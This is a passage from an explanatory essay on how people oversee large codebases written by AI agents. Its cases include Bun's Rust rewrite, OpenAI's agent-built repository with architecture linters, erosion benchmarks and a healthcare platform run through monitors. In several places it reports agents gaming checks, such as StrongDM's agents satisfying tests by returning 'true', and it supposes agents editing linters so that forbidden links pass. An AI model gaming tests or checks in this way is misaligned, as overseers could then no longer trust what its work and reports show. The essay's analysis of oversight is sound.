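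Developers working in Zig had no reason to check that code inside an assertion would still run in a release build. The old test suite could therefore show that Bun still did what people had thought to test, but it was much weaker evidence that the translation had introduced no new kinds of mistake.

### Why this was a favourable case

When agents write new software, people often disagree about what it should do. With Bun, anyone unsure how it should handle an odd input could run the old version and see. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification, but warns that agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. The 64 in place of 2,048 is a small example of this.

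The tests also carried over unchanged. They were written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and checked what Bun did when it ran a program, so they worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. If the tests had been in Zig, agents would have had to translate them too, and could have introduced the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests.

Sumner's third advantage was that the team could still navigate the code. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the mechanical translation. In Naur's terms, the team kept most of its theory of the program. They had to learn some new structure, because the agents split a single unit into about 100 and moved code to make the units fit together. But a developer who knew where Bun decides whether two names clash could recognise the corresponding Rust function.

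The programmer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), rejects the view that the project was easy because the agents had an oracle to check their work against. He argues that AI can produce highly complex software if someone builds a verification system and directs the AI properly. He may be right, but for new software, building the verification system is most of the difficulty, as StrongDM found. The Pragmatic Engineer adds that a team repeating the Bun rewrite would need a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well.

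These advantages also shrink over time. Sumner plans to gradually reshape the Rust so that it looks less like Zig, and there is no old behavior to compare new features against. In August, the developer Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in the previous month by Bun's bot and 790 by Sumner (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). The project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, and Piirainen quotes Sumner as writing that most of them now "come from Claude prompting Claude". The team understood the code it merged in May because it had understood the Zig, but that gives little assurance about code that agents have added since.

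### Andrew Kelley's objections

The best-known critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the test suite missed so many bugs in the Zig code if it is good enough to justify trusting a million unreviewed lines of Rust.

This objection is fair to anyone who claims the tests show that Bun has no bugs. Sumner only needed them to show that the new version was about as good as the old one, and he was relying on Rust's compiler to catch some of the memory mistakes the tests had missed. The suite was useful for that purpose but incomplete, as the 19 regressions show. The word "unreviewed" is also disputable, because AI reviewers had examined all of the code and Sumner some of it, although no person had read most of it.

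Kelley also thinks Sumner credits Rust with improvements that came from ordinary engineering. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2 to 5 percent to a compiler technique that, according to Kelley, Zig had supported all along. Some of the work that made Bun smaller also had nothing to do with the language. Kelley thinks projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending time finding them. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed the old Bun around the clock, feeding it random inputs to provoke failures, but Kelley says the team told him it wasn't fuzzing anything.

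Kelley's relationship with Sumner had broken down by then, and the post is partly a personal attack, but these technical points don't depend on that attack. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) replies that Sumner followed a serious procedure, with written rules, a trial run, hostile reviewers and corrections, and describes the result as engineering that uses AI as a multiplier. This answers the charge of carelessness but doesn't show that Rust was the better choice, because nobody spent the same 11 days and $165,000 of AI use on improving the Zig code.

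### A fault that behaviour tests can't see

Two days after the merge, programmers on Hacker News were discussing a report of undefined behaviour in the new code, meaning that the language sets no limits on what the program might do. Rust guarantees that this can't happen in ordinary, "safe" code. Blocks marked "unsafe" allow riskier operations, but programmers must prevent undefined behaviour there themselves.

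Random Chaos describes how code in the report broke that promise. A programmer gives Bun's `PathString` type some text, frees the memory that holds the text, and then asks `PathString` for the text. `PathString` returns a reference to memory that is no longer valid. The programmer never has to write "unsafe", because the dangerous step is inside `PathString`. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), someone proposed marking the function as unsafe. Anyone using it would then know they have to guard against the mistake, though the marking wouldn't prevent it.

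Defenders replied that this was normal in a first translation from a language without Rust's checks, that only Bun's own code used `PathString`, and that the team hadn't released the new version. They also thought the report's title, which says the code "fails basic miri checks", was misleading, because Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for undefined behaviour, finds this fault only if somebody writes a test that triggers it. The Rust project also says that Miri checks only particular runs and can't establish that code is safe however people use it.

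The replies are reasonable, but the fault matters for a team that can't read its code. In July, unsafe blocks made up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. If all the risky code is inside those blocks, people know which lines to read, and reading them would take 135 hours at the careful rate. A function wrongly declared safe undermines this, because a mistake in any of the other 753,000 lines can then corrupt memory. A test suite that checks only Bun's behaviour could still pass. By July the team was running Miri on a growing part of the code.

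### From the merge to November

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. Sumner writes that it started 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files and a Bun version number that was not yet on general release. This confirms that Anthropic was using the code on a large scale, but it doesn't show how well the code worked.

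Sumner had announced the stable release, Bun 1.4, for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August. Bun (2026) reports that the release fixed more than 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. By Sumner's account, the team had meanwhile put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and run 100 billion fuzz tests on the parts of Bun that read files and code. The fuzzing led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed.

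The next version, 1.4.1, fixed 202 more issues. In its release notes, Bun labels at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, a common way of deleting a folder and its contents failed, and some Macs couldn't find addresses on a company's private network. Bun doesn't say which regressions came from the translation and which from the many features the team added after it. The test suite, with more than a million assertions, hadn't caught any of them. Sumner made his count of 19 before most users had the Rust version.

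Fixes have continued at a similar pace. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 on 10 October, and version 1.4.4 followed later that month. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, moved its Bun service to 1.4.4 on 30 October. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) notes that this version includes fixes from Bun's October security advisories. The two it names concern a decompression component and a compromised security certificate, and neither is evidence of a fault in the translation. In November, the Japanese blog post *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026) reported that four things broke when the blogger moved existing projects to 1.4.4, all of which could be fixed with small edits to the projects.

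The rewrite has held up in heavy use so far, although users and later checks have steadily found faults. That is probably acceptable for software whose owners can ship a repair within days, but it would be less acceptable if the first sign of a fault were a stolen database.

### GitHub's rewrite in 128 steps

GitHub took a slower approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. The new code is more than 800,000 lines long. One engineer, Stephen Toub of Microsoft, led most of the work, with a team supporting him. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex reports that the work took about $120,000 in AI use and roughly three weeks of Toub's time.

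The GitHub team replaced one component per pull request and kept releasing the product throughout, 135 times. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review. The old and new parts had to work together in the meantime, which requires extra connecting code. Sumner had rejected an incremental rewrite of Bun because it adds temporary code that people can only hope to delete later.

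That extra code let GitHub learn from real use as it went. If something broke after a release, the team had only a few recently moved components to check, and it could revert one without undoing the rest. Careful reading was still mostly impractical because the average pull request contained more than 6,000 new lines, which would take about 31 hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

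## OpenAI's million-line product: automatic checks on architecture

The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent started from programs whose structure people already knew. In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI instead started from an empty repository and decided that no person would type any of the code. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the repository held about a million lines, all produced by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The total includes tests, documentation and internal tools as well as the product, a desktop application that hundreds of OpenAI employees had used.

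Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day, and estimate that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. People could review pull requests but didn't have to. The average works out at about 670 lines per request, so an engineer who read all of their own at Kemerer and Paulk's careful rate would have needed nearly 12 hours a day.

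Agents did most of the reviewing instead. Codex checked its own change, asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until they approved it. At first this process sometimes never ended, because the agent that wrote the code accepted every comment. In an April interview (Latent Space: *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*), Lopopolo says the team solved this by telling the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and allowing the authoring agents to postpone or reject suggestions. This let changes go through, but it also made the only review that many of them received before merging less strict. A person still prepares each release and approves a short trial of the app before users get it.

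Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code, and finds little in the account about checking that the product works as intended. Lopopolo does describe agents that operate the app, reproduce a bug and record a video of the repair, but does not say how many faults reached users.

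### Six layers and one direction

To keep the code in order, the team divided each area of the product, such as app settings, into the same six layers, called Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Judging by their names, these run from definitions of data, through settings, storage and business logic, to the screens that people use. Code in one layer may use code in another, but only in one direction along this sequence. Services that the whole product needs, such as login and usage measurement, must come in through a single interface called Providers, and the rules forbid all other links.

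Lopopolo writes that companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. His team needed it early because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. By April the code had about 500 packages, which is a lot for seven people. Lopopolo told Latent Space that each engineer was doing the work of 10 to 50, and that dividing the code this way kept them from getting in one another's way.

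The team enforces the rules with linters, which are programs that scan code for forbidden patterns without running it, and structural tests, which examine how the parts connect. Other linters limit file size and require consistent names. Codex wrote all of these checks. When a linter finds a violation, the agent receives an error message with instructions for fixing it. The rules leave many details open. For example, Codex must check the form of incoming data where it enters the system, but can choose how.

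### Comparing the intended design with the code

Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan described a general method for such comparisons in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995). Adapted to a set of permitted links, it works like this:

1. List the modules in the intended design and the links it permits between them.
2. Search the code for every place where one file uses something from another.
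3. Assign each file to a module, usually by its folder, and report any file that fits nowhere.
4. Turn each link between files into a link between modules, and ignore links within a single module.
5. Compare these links with the intended ones.

Each link then falls into one of three groups. If P is the set of links in the design and A is the set of links in the code, agreements are in both (A ∩ P), forbidden links are only in the code (A \ P), and missing links are only in the design (P \ A). Murphy and colleagues called these groups convergence, divergence and absence.

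Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples has five modules: Screens, Orders, Payments, Bank and Storage. Its lead engineer intends Screens to use Orders, Orders to use Payments and Storage, and Payments to use Bank and Storage. Five modules allow 20 one-way links, so this design permits five and forbids 15. The check finds the following:

| Link between files | Link between modules | Result |
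|---|---|---|
| Checkout page uses order code | Screens → Orders | Agreement |
| Order code uses charging code | Orders → Payments | Agreement |
| Order code uses database code | Orders → Storage | Agreement |
| Charging code uses bank connection | Payments → Bank | Agreement |
| Refund code uses bank connection | Orders → Bank | Forbidden link |
| None found | Payments → Storage | Missing link |

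Because of the forbidden link, refunds bypass the Payments module and any protection it has against sending money twice. The missing link may be more serious. The engineer expected Payments to record each attempt to charge a card, but it stores nothing, so if the program crashes during a payment, it has no record of whether the customer has already paid.

A linter that only blocks forbidden links would catch the refund problem but miss the missing record, because Payments is allowed, but not required, to use Storage. The layer rules Lopopolo describes work this way. Murphy and colleagues instead wanted to help an engineer understand an existing system. In their main example, an engineer applied the method to NetBSD, a 250,000-line operating system, and within a few hours had a useful overview of how its virtual memory worked. A missing link is valuable for that purpose because it shows the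 engineer that their picture of the system is wrong.

The search can also miss links between modules. Two modules may read the same database table, or one may act on a message the other sends, without either mentioning the other in its code. A change to one can then break the other.

### Fitness functions

Checks like these are one kind of architectural fitness function, a term that Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Patrick Kua popularised in *Building Evolutionary Architectures* (2017). They took it from evolutionary computing, where a fitness function scores how close a candidate solution comes to the goal. In architecture, it means any objective test of a quality that the system should keep as it changes. The shop could measure how long its checkout page takes to load, or search the logs for card numbers that should never appear there. Lopopolo describes asking Codex to make sure the product's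 service starts in under 800 milliseconds. Measuring that startup time on every change would be a fitness function for speed.

Teams can write structural tests with existing tools. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, mentions ArchUnit, which tests Java programs. But it is easier to start with such rules than to add them later. Böckeler compares adding them later to running a code checker on an old program for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

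An agent can pass a fitness function and still defeat its purpose. For example, if a linter limits file length, the agent can comply by splitting a tangled file in two without untangling the code.

### One rule in three versions

Even a perfect dependency check can miss a contradiction. Suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more and otherwise charges $6. Over several months, agents implement this rule in three places. The checkout page applies it to the total before discounts. The order code applies it to the total after discounts, but mistakenly requires more than $50. The refund code also uses the total after discounts, but correctly accepts exactly $50.

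A customer buys goods for $55 with a $5 coupon. The checkout page shows free delivery because $55 is over the limit, but the order code charges $6 for delivery because the discounted total is exactly $50. When the customer returns everything, the refund code treats delivery as free and doesn't refund the $6.

Every link between these modules is allowed. Copying the rule creates fewer links than sharing it would, so an agent that runs into a forbidden link may write its own version of the rule instead. Programs that search for duplicated code may also miss the copies, since the three calculations look different. A test that bought and returned this order would expose the fault, but someone would have to think of combining a coupon with a return. Someone also has to decide whether the limit applies before or after discounts, which is a business decision that can't be worked out from the code.

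OpenAI's team tries to prevent such copies. One of its "golden principles" is that agents should prefer shared code to writing their own helper functions. This would make three separate delivery rules less likely, but an agent looking for them afterwards would have to recognise that three different calculations serve the same purpose.

### Documents, grades and the end of clean-up Fridays

The team also keeps written instructions for agents. At first these were in one large file, but it took up context the agents needed for the task and went out of date. A map of about 100 lines replaced it, pointing to more detailed documents on designs, plans, decisions and known problems. The team keeps these documents with the code because Codex can't look up what was said in a meeting. Linters check that the documents link to one another and follow the right structure, and a "doc-gardening" agent looks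 for documents that no longer match the code's behavior.

One document grades each area and layer of the product. According to Latent Space, it is a simple table that Codex uses to compare the code with the written rules and propose follow-up work for itself. This is a sensible way to direct repairs, but good grades aren't independent evidence that the design is sound, because they come from the same kind of model that wrote the code.

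Engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as the amount of code grew. Agents now scan regularly for departures from the golden principles, update the grades and submit small repairs. Lopopolo writes that a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, after which they merge automatically. An engineer who reviews 200 lines an hour reads about three lines in a minute. They could spot an obviously wrong repair in that time but would learn very little about the code. The tedious Friday sessions had given people a regular reason to look at what the agents had built.

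When something goes wrong, the team often turns the lesson into a rule. Lopopolo told Latent Space about an alert caused by a missing timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. He would ask Codex to add the timeout and to change the reliability documents to require one for every network request. The interviewer worried that such a rule applies everywhere and permanently, even though its author may not have considered the exceptions. At the shop, for example, a program that treated every timeout as a failed payment might charge a card twice.

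### Agentic entropy

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term "agentic entropy" to describe how agents' changes gradually depart from a system's intended design. The idea builds on computer scientist Meir Lehman's observation that software grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. Agents make changes much faster than people do, and each agent usually sees only part of the system. A change can therefore be correct for that part and still damage the system as a whole.

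In the main example, a web application's design requires all database access to pass through one data-access layer. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by adding a cache, which stores recent results. The agent fills the cache by querying the database directly from the code that handles web requests. Pages load faster, all the tests pass, and a reviewer who sees only the edited lines may find nothing wrong. But the data-access layer is no longer the only route to the database, and later agents may copy the shortcut.

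Agents can also damage a design by tidying it. Old programs often contain delays or apparently pointless checks that handle an undocumented quirk. The thirty-second wait in the shop's payment code might be one of these. If an agent removed it, the code could still pass every test and fail only when the bank is busy. As this drift makes the system harder to understand, overloaded reviewers notice less of it.

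*Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes giving agents the design rules in a form that software can check, and recording each agent's reasoning and tool use while it works. A program would compare the agent's stated intentions with the rules and display the agent's steps as a graph. A reviewer should then be able to reconstruct the main steps unaided. If they can't, that would be a warning that people are losing track. The paper also proposes a rough index of how well reviewers keep up.

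Nobody has tested this system, and the caching example is a weak argument for recording an agent's reasoning. The shortcut is a forbidden link, so an ordinary dependency check would find it in the code, whatever the agent wrote. A record of reasoning could help more with the delivery rule, if the agent had noted that it was writing a new version because it couldn't find the old one. But developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews rarely read agents' logs, and they may not read a graph of the same material either. The more original idea is to test whether the reviewer can explain what happened.

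### Measuring decay over many changes

Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't know how the coherence of a system built entirely by agents will develop over years. The repository was only five months old at the time. Researchers have measured what happens over shorter sequences of changes, mostly without checks like OpenAI's.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them build small programs and then extend them repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. In one problem, an agent writes a tool that searches Python code, then has to add other programming languages, more complex searches and automatic repairs. At each step, it receives its own earlier code and a description of what the program should do, but no record of its previous reasoning and no access to the tests. An agent that makes a poor design choice at the start therefore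 has to build on it in later steps.

The researchers measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that comes from complicated functions. They define a function's "mass" as its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. If a program has ten functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each, their combined mass is 10 × 5 × √16 = 200. One more function with 30 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 30 × √100 = 300, so the program's erosion is 300/500, or 60 percent.

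Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. In one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Across all the agents' work, erosion averaged 68 percent, compared with 34 percent in 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was also more than twice as repetitive or wordy as the code in those projects.

That comparison is limited because the human projects include large, mature frameworks, while the agents built small programs from scratch. The rates of decay are even harder to compare. Erosion rose by 2.6 percentage points per step for agents and 0.5 for people, but each agent step adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from commits sampled across a project's history.

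None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the steps. Newer models probably do better on the tests but won't necessarily write better-structured code. Average erosion fell from 73 percent with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49 percent with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76 percent with Claude Opus 4.7.

With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49 to 21 percent, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Across the models tested, such prompts made agents' initial code cleaner but didn't reliably slow its decay. This supports OpenAI's decision to enforce rules with software instead of relying on instructions. However, a layer check wouldn't detect this kind of erosion, because a 240-line function can be in the right layer and use only permitted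 links.

Sagenschneider (2026) tested architecture more directly in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 made the same 60 changes to a program for a veterinary clinic, each adding or revising a business rule. Half the runs used Spring, a common Java framework, where the agent typically added each rule to an existing function. The others used OfficeFloor, where each rule became a new function in a chain. Sagenschneider ran both versions ten times under each of five sets of conditions, producing 6,000 implementations.

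The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7 to 20 percent, depending on how Sagenschneider measured it. Its arrangement varied much more. Under four conditions, which ranged from a bare request to a prompt containing the formula for structural quality, the arrangement of the Spring code shifted 2.7 to 10 times as far as that of the OfficeFloor code. Only the fifth condition, in which a second agent reviewed each change, clearly affected OfficeFloor's arrangement, making the code more concentrated.

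So a strict structure can stay intact even when people give agents different instructions, as OpenAI's team hoped. Sagenschneider works on OfficeFloor but also reports results unfavourable to it, with the more concentrated code doing better on measures of comprehension, cost and time. Orlanski and colleagues count concentrated complexity as decay, yet one long function may sometimes be easier to work with than sixty short ones spread across a project. A structural score alone can't show which is better for the people responsible for the code.

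### What OpenAI's engineers could still see

OpenAI's team arranged its code primarily for agents. Lopopolo writes that the result doesn't always suit human tastes, and that this is fine if the code is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. The team also had Codex rewrite parts of some public libraries so that agents could inspect and change everything, but the rewritten code has no outside author who might be able to explain it.

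Much of what helps agents should help people too. If every area has the same six layers, an engineer who learns one area knows where to look in the others. Kohl and Carro (2026), in *When Code Becomes Abundant*, call architecture a "control surface" because clear boundaries give people places to constrain and audit what AI produces. They regard bad architecture as a loss of human agency as well as technical debt, though they support this only with reasoning and a hypothetical example about a bank. In the shop, if only the Payments module can contact the bank, the owner can stop all charges by switching off that module. If refunds have their own connection, the owner may not know that money is still moving.

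But someone can know where things belong in the code without knowing what is there. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had "lost track very often" of the state of the code. In one case, a colleague replaced the tool that agents used to operate the app with a new background program. Lopopolo did not know, because Codex kept working and the change only made it better. The change broke no rules, so a coherence check would not have flagged it.

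He compares his position to leading an organisation of 500 people, where it would be wrong to study every pull request. He looks at a sample of the code, usually after it has merged, to find out where the agents are struggling. This is a reasonable way to direct a large group, but here no human author can explain the code afterwards. The nearest substitute for an author's explanation is the set of plans and decision logs that Codex keeps.

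The team shares knowledge in a daily 45-minute meeting, which takes more than five hours of working time a day across seven people. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, thinks some exchange of this kind is necessary, 龙玥 reports in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. He expects software to take over checking code for correctness and security, but says that review was always also a way for people to share information and agree on what they were doing. He thinks that conversation still has to happen somewhere, though not necessarily in a pull request. He also thinks that once people have agreed what a component must do, they needn't worry much about what is inside it. The three delivery rules are a problem for this view, since each component could look reasonable to someone who examined it alone.

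Later changes took people further from the work. By January, each engineer on the team was merging five to ten pull requests a day, or 35 to 70 for a team of seven. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that most people could manage three to five Codex sessions at once before they forgot which was doing what. The team therefore built Symphony, which gives every open task on a project board its own agent and restarts any agent that stalls. Some teams at OpenAI merged six times as many pull requests within three weeks.

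People no longer had to keep track of the sessions, but they lost the chance to correct an agent halfway through a task, and some results missed the point entirely. Agents could now add tasks to the board for people to assess and schedule. Symphony's specification requires logs but makes a status display that people can read optional.

OpenAI has since used the method for the advertising product in ChatGPT, which Codex agents also built without any human-written code. In November, InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) summarised a talk about the product by OpenAI's Brian Yang, who described batched reviews of pull requests and several layers of testing. He said the process still fails in some ways, including sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt it gradually.

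### Making the checks useful to people

*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a large industrial company where an agent drafts architecture design documents and a person has to approve each one. In 13 matched pairs, the agent's version scored a median of 19 points higher than the human original for qualities such as completeness and consistency. Better templates and more background material account for part of the gain, and the scores don't measure whether the design itself is good. Eleven of the 13 practitioners interviewed rejected using agents' documents that nobody had reviewed, and one warned that a polished document might tempt reviewers to skip the review.

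People also need to know why a design is the way it is. Software architect Tracy Bannon calls it "architectural amnesia" when teams move so fast that they stop making deliberate design decisions. The remedy in Bannon's *Agents, Architecture, & Amnesia* is a short record of each important decision, including the alternatives and what should prompt the team to reconsider it. For the shop's rule about contacting the bank, the team might write that a single connection prevents double charges, and that they should revisit the rule if they add a second bank. An engineer can judge from this record, but not from the linter's error message alone, whether an exception is safe.

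People should also keep control of the checkers. If agents can change both the code and the linter, an agent may make a forbidden link pass by adding it to the permitted links, much as StrongDM's agents satisfied tests by returning "true". A team could require a person to approve any change to the permitted links or to the list of which files belong to which module. Such changes should be rare enough for that person to read each one properly. An engineer can also test the linter without reading its code, by adding a forbidden link and seeing whether the linter reports it.

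Finally, Murphy and colleagues' method could measure whether the engineers are keeping up with the code. Once a month, each engineer would draw the links they believe exist between the main modules, before seeing the real ones. The comparison would test the engineer's knowledge as well as the code. If the shop's lead engineer leaves out the link from refunds to the bank and draws one from Payments to Storage that doesn't exist, the team learns that the engineer misunderstands how the shop handles money. A linter that simply had an agent repair the forbidden link would not have corrected that misunderstanding.

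## A healthcare platform supervised through monitors and summary reports

OpenAI's engineers could read their agents' code when they had time. A person who can't read code has to judge a system by using it and by reading other software's reports about it, which are often condensed into an aggregate dashboard.

Monitoring software condenses agents' logs in stages. Suppose a clinic's forty agents write 200,000 lines of logs overnight. One program groups the lines into 900 jobs, and a check marks each job as passed or failed. Another program calculates that 98 percent passed, and the display shows a green light because somebody set the limit at 95. A manager can read the light in a second but can't tell from it what people decided to count as a job, what they counted as passing or where they set the limit.

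### Australia's "control tower"

On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced guidance for government bodies that use AI agents. Under criterion AGT.8.2, agencies should set up a "control tower", a central layer of software that monitors and manages all their agents. The DTA says managers, system owners and governance teams can use it to see which agents are running, what they cost, what risks they pose and whether they comply with regulations.

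A control tower may collect live data on each agent's health, version and operational status, trace errors, and produce audit trails and compliance reports. It may also track how much text the AI models process and what larger and smaller models cost. Most of this describes how the agents are running, which is only a proxy for whether the public gets the right service. An agent that misfiled every pension claim could still be reported as healthy, up to date and cheap to run. The DTA's list also includes "recommending or automating actions to manage incidents", so a control tower may also respond to incidents automatically.

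Agencies don't have to build an aggregate dashboard. AGT.8.2 is only a "recommended" criterion in the DTA's technical standard, whereas an agency must satisfy the "required" criteria to meet the standard. AGT.8.1 is required, but it only obliges an agency to monitor its agents continuously, not to bring the results together in one place. Agencies that adopt the standard are accountable for meeting it, which suggests that even the required criteria don't bind the others. The DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes its guidance as best practice that agencies "are expected to apply". Australian Government Architecture's separate *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* is mandatory for non-corporate departments and agencies, meaning those that are legally part of the Commonwealth.

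The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Companies must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their capacities and limits, monitor them for anomalies, interpret their output correctly, override them and bring them to a safe stop. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't require a dashboard, and one that showed only a green light probably wouldn't satisfy it, because overseers couldn't use it to interpret the system's output.

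Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent that writes scheduling software probably isn't a high-risk system in its own right, so most software teams will have no duty under Article 14 to understand what their agents have built.

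### An operator who couldn't have written the platform

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents wrote. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built it herself. The platform helped a healthcare practice with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, while background programs controlled access, made backups and ran audits. It was subject to US health-privacy law. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of decision logs, incident records and audit reports.

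She could judge parts of the platform, such as the scheduling pages, by using them. But she couldn't tell this way whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, so she depended on monitors and reports for those.

For each new feature, she described what she wanted and the agent proposed an approach, which she approved or revised before the agent wrote any code. The finished change had to pass the project's tests. A separate agent then reviewed it in a fresh context, as Bun's AI reviewers did. The change then went to a private staging site, a working copy of the platform where she could try it without affecting the practice. It reached production only after she explicitly approved it.

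File permissions and the design of the system kept coding agents from ever having access to the practice's live data, so the protection didn't depend on agents following instructions.

She also controlled what the agents carried over from one session to the next. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the main agent first read a rulebook, lists of current tasks and issues, and instructions for recurring jobs. At the end of a session, agents could propose lessons for later use, and she decided which to keep. Leaving that decision to a person was sensible, because a bad lesson could affect every later session.

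Besides the reviews of single changes, the operator commissioned broader audits, in which newly started agents searched larger parts of the platform and its records for anything the usual process had missed. For difficult decisions, she could consult what Ferris and Bonilla call a multi-model council, in which AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same question without seeing one another's responses. Each model gave a recommendation with reasons and risks.

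The council's independence has limits. If three models disagree about how to encrypt a database, a person without technical training still has to choose between them. The models may also share a blind spot even when they agree, as StrongDM's AI models might. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the everyday reviews carry this risk, since Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, reviewed it and carried out the audits.

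Still, this was much less work for her than approving every command, which people soon do out of habit. She made her decisions at the points where an agent's work would become permanent or affect the practice. This seems to have given her meaningful control over features she could try on the staging site, since she could see what was wrong and refuse to release them. For everything else, she had to rely on reports, several of which were misleading.

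### Four misleading signals

Several of the backup monitors checked whether intermediate steps had happened, but not whether a usable backup existed. For example, a monitor could confirm that a nightly program started, copied the database, compressed the copy and uploaded it, even if the copy was empty or nobody had the key to decrypt it. The practice needs to be able to get its records back, and the direct test is to restore a backup on a spare machine and look for last week's appointments. Checking that a file exists is quicker, which makes it a tempting proxy.

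One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. On a display that shows only failures, an audit that never ran looks the same as one that found nothing wrong. A better display would also show when the audit last finished, and a separate program could raise an alert when that date gets too old. That program could stop too, so eventually a person has to check the date. Bainbridge raised the same problem when she asked who notices when the alarm system fails.

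The pass rate in another report covered only checks that had returned results and left out any that were missing. If 120 checks were due and 90 returned results, all passing, the report would show a pass rate of 100 percent, even though only 75 percent of the checks due were known to have passed.

More generally, if P checks pass, F fail and M return nothing, this kind of report shows P/(P + F). The true rate could be as low as P/(P + F + M), if all the missing checks would have failed, or as high as (P + M)/(P + F + M), if they would all have passed. Here are some examples with 120 checks due:

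| Passed | Failed | No result | Reported pass rate | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 5 | 0 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 90 | 0 | 30 | 100% | 75% to 100% |
| 85 | 5 | 30 | 94.4% | 70.8% to 95.8% |
| 85 | 0 | 35 | 100% | 70.8% to 100% |

The last two rows show that if five failing checks crash and stop returning results, the reported rate rises from 94.4 to 100 percent, even though the system is no better and may be worse. This could easily happen, because a fault that breaks part of a system can also break the check that examines it. It's safer to display all three counts than a single percentage.

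The most serious incident began when a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. This kind of mistake can keep itself going. For example, if a payroll program needs 50 minutes and a monitor restarts anything that runs for longer than 30, the program will never finish and the monitor will keep restarting it.

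Even an accurate monitor can do a lot of damage this way if real failures are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 jobs get stuck. A monitor catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 3 percent of the 990 healthy jobs, or about 30. It classifies 97 percent of the jobs correctly, but about three out of four of its repairs would be to jobs that were working.

Such a monitor could message a person, or try one repair and then stop. Trying a repair is better for a fault at three in the morning, when nobody would read the message. An Australian agency that lets its control tower respond to incidents automatically would face the same choice, and should decide separately what the tower may observe and what it may change.

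### Planting faults to test the tests

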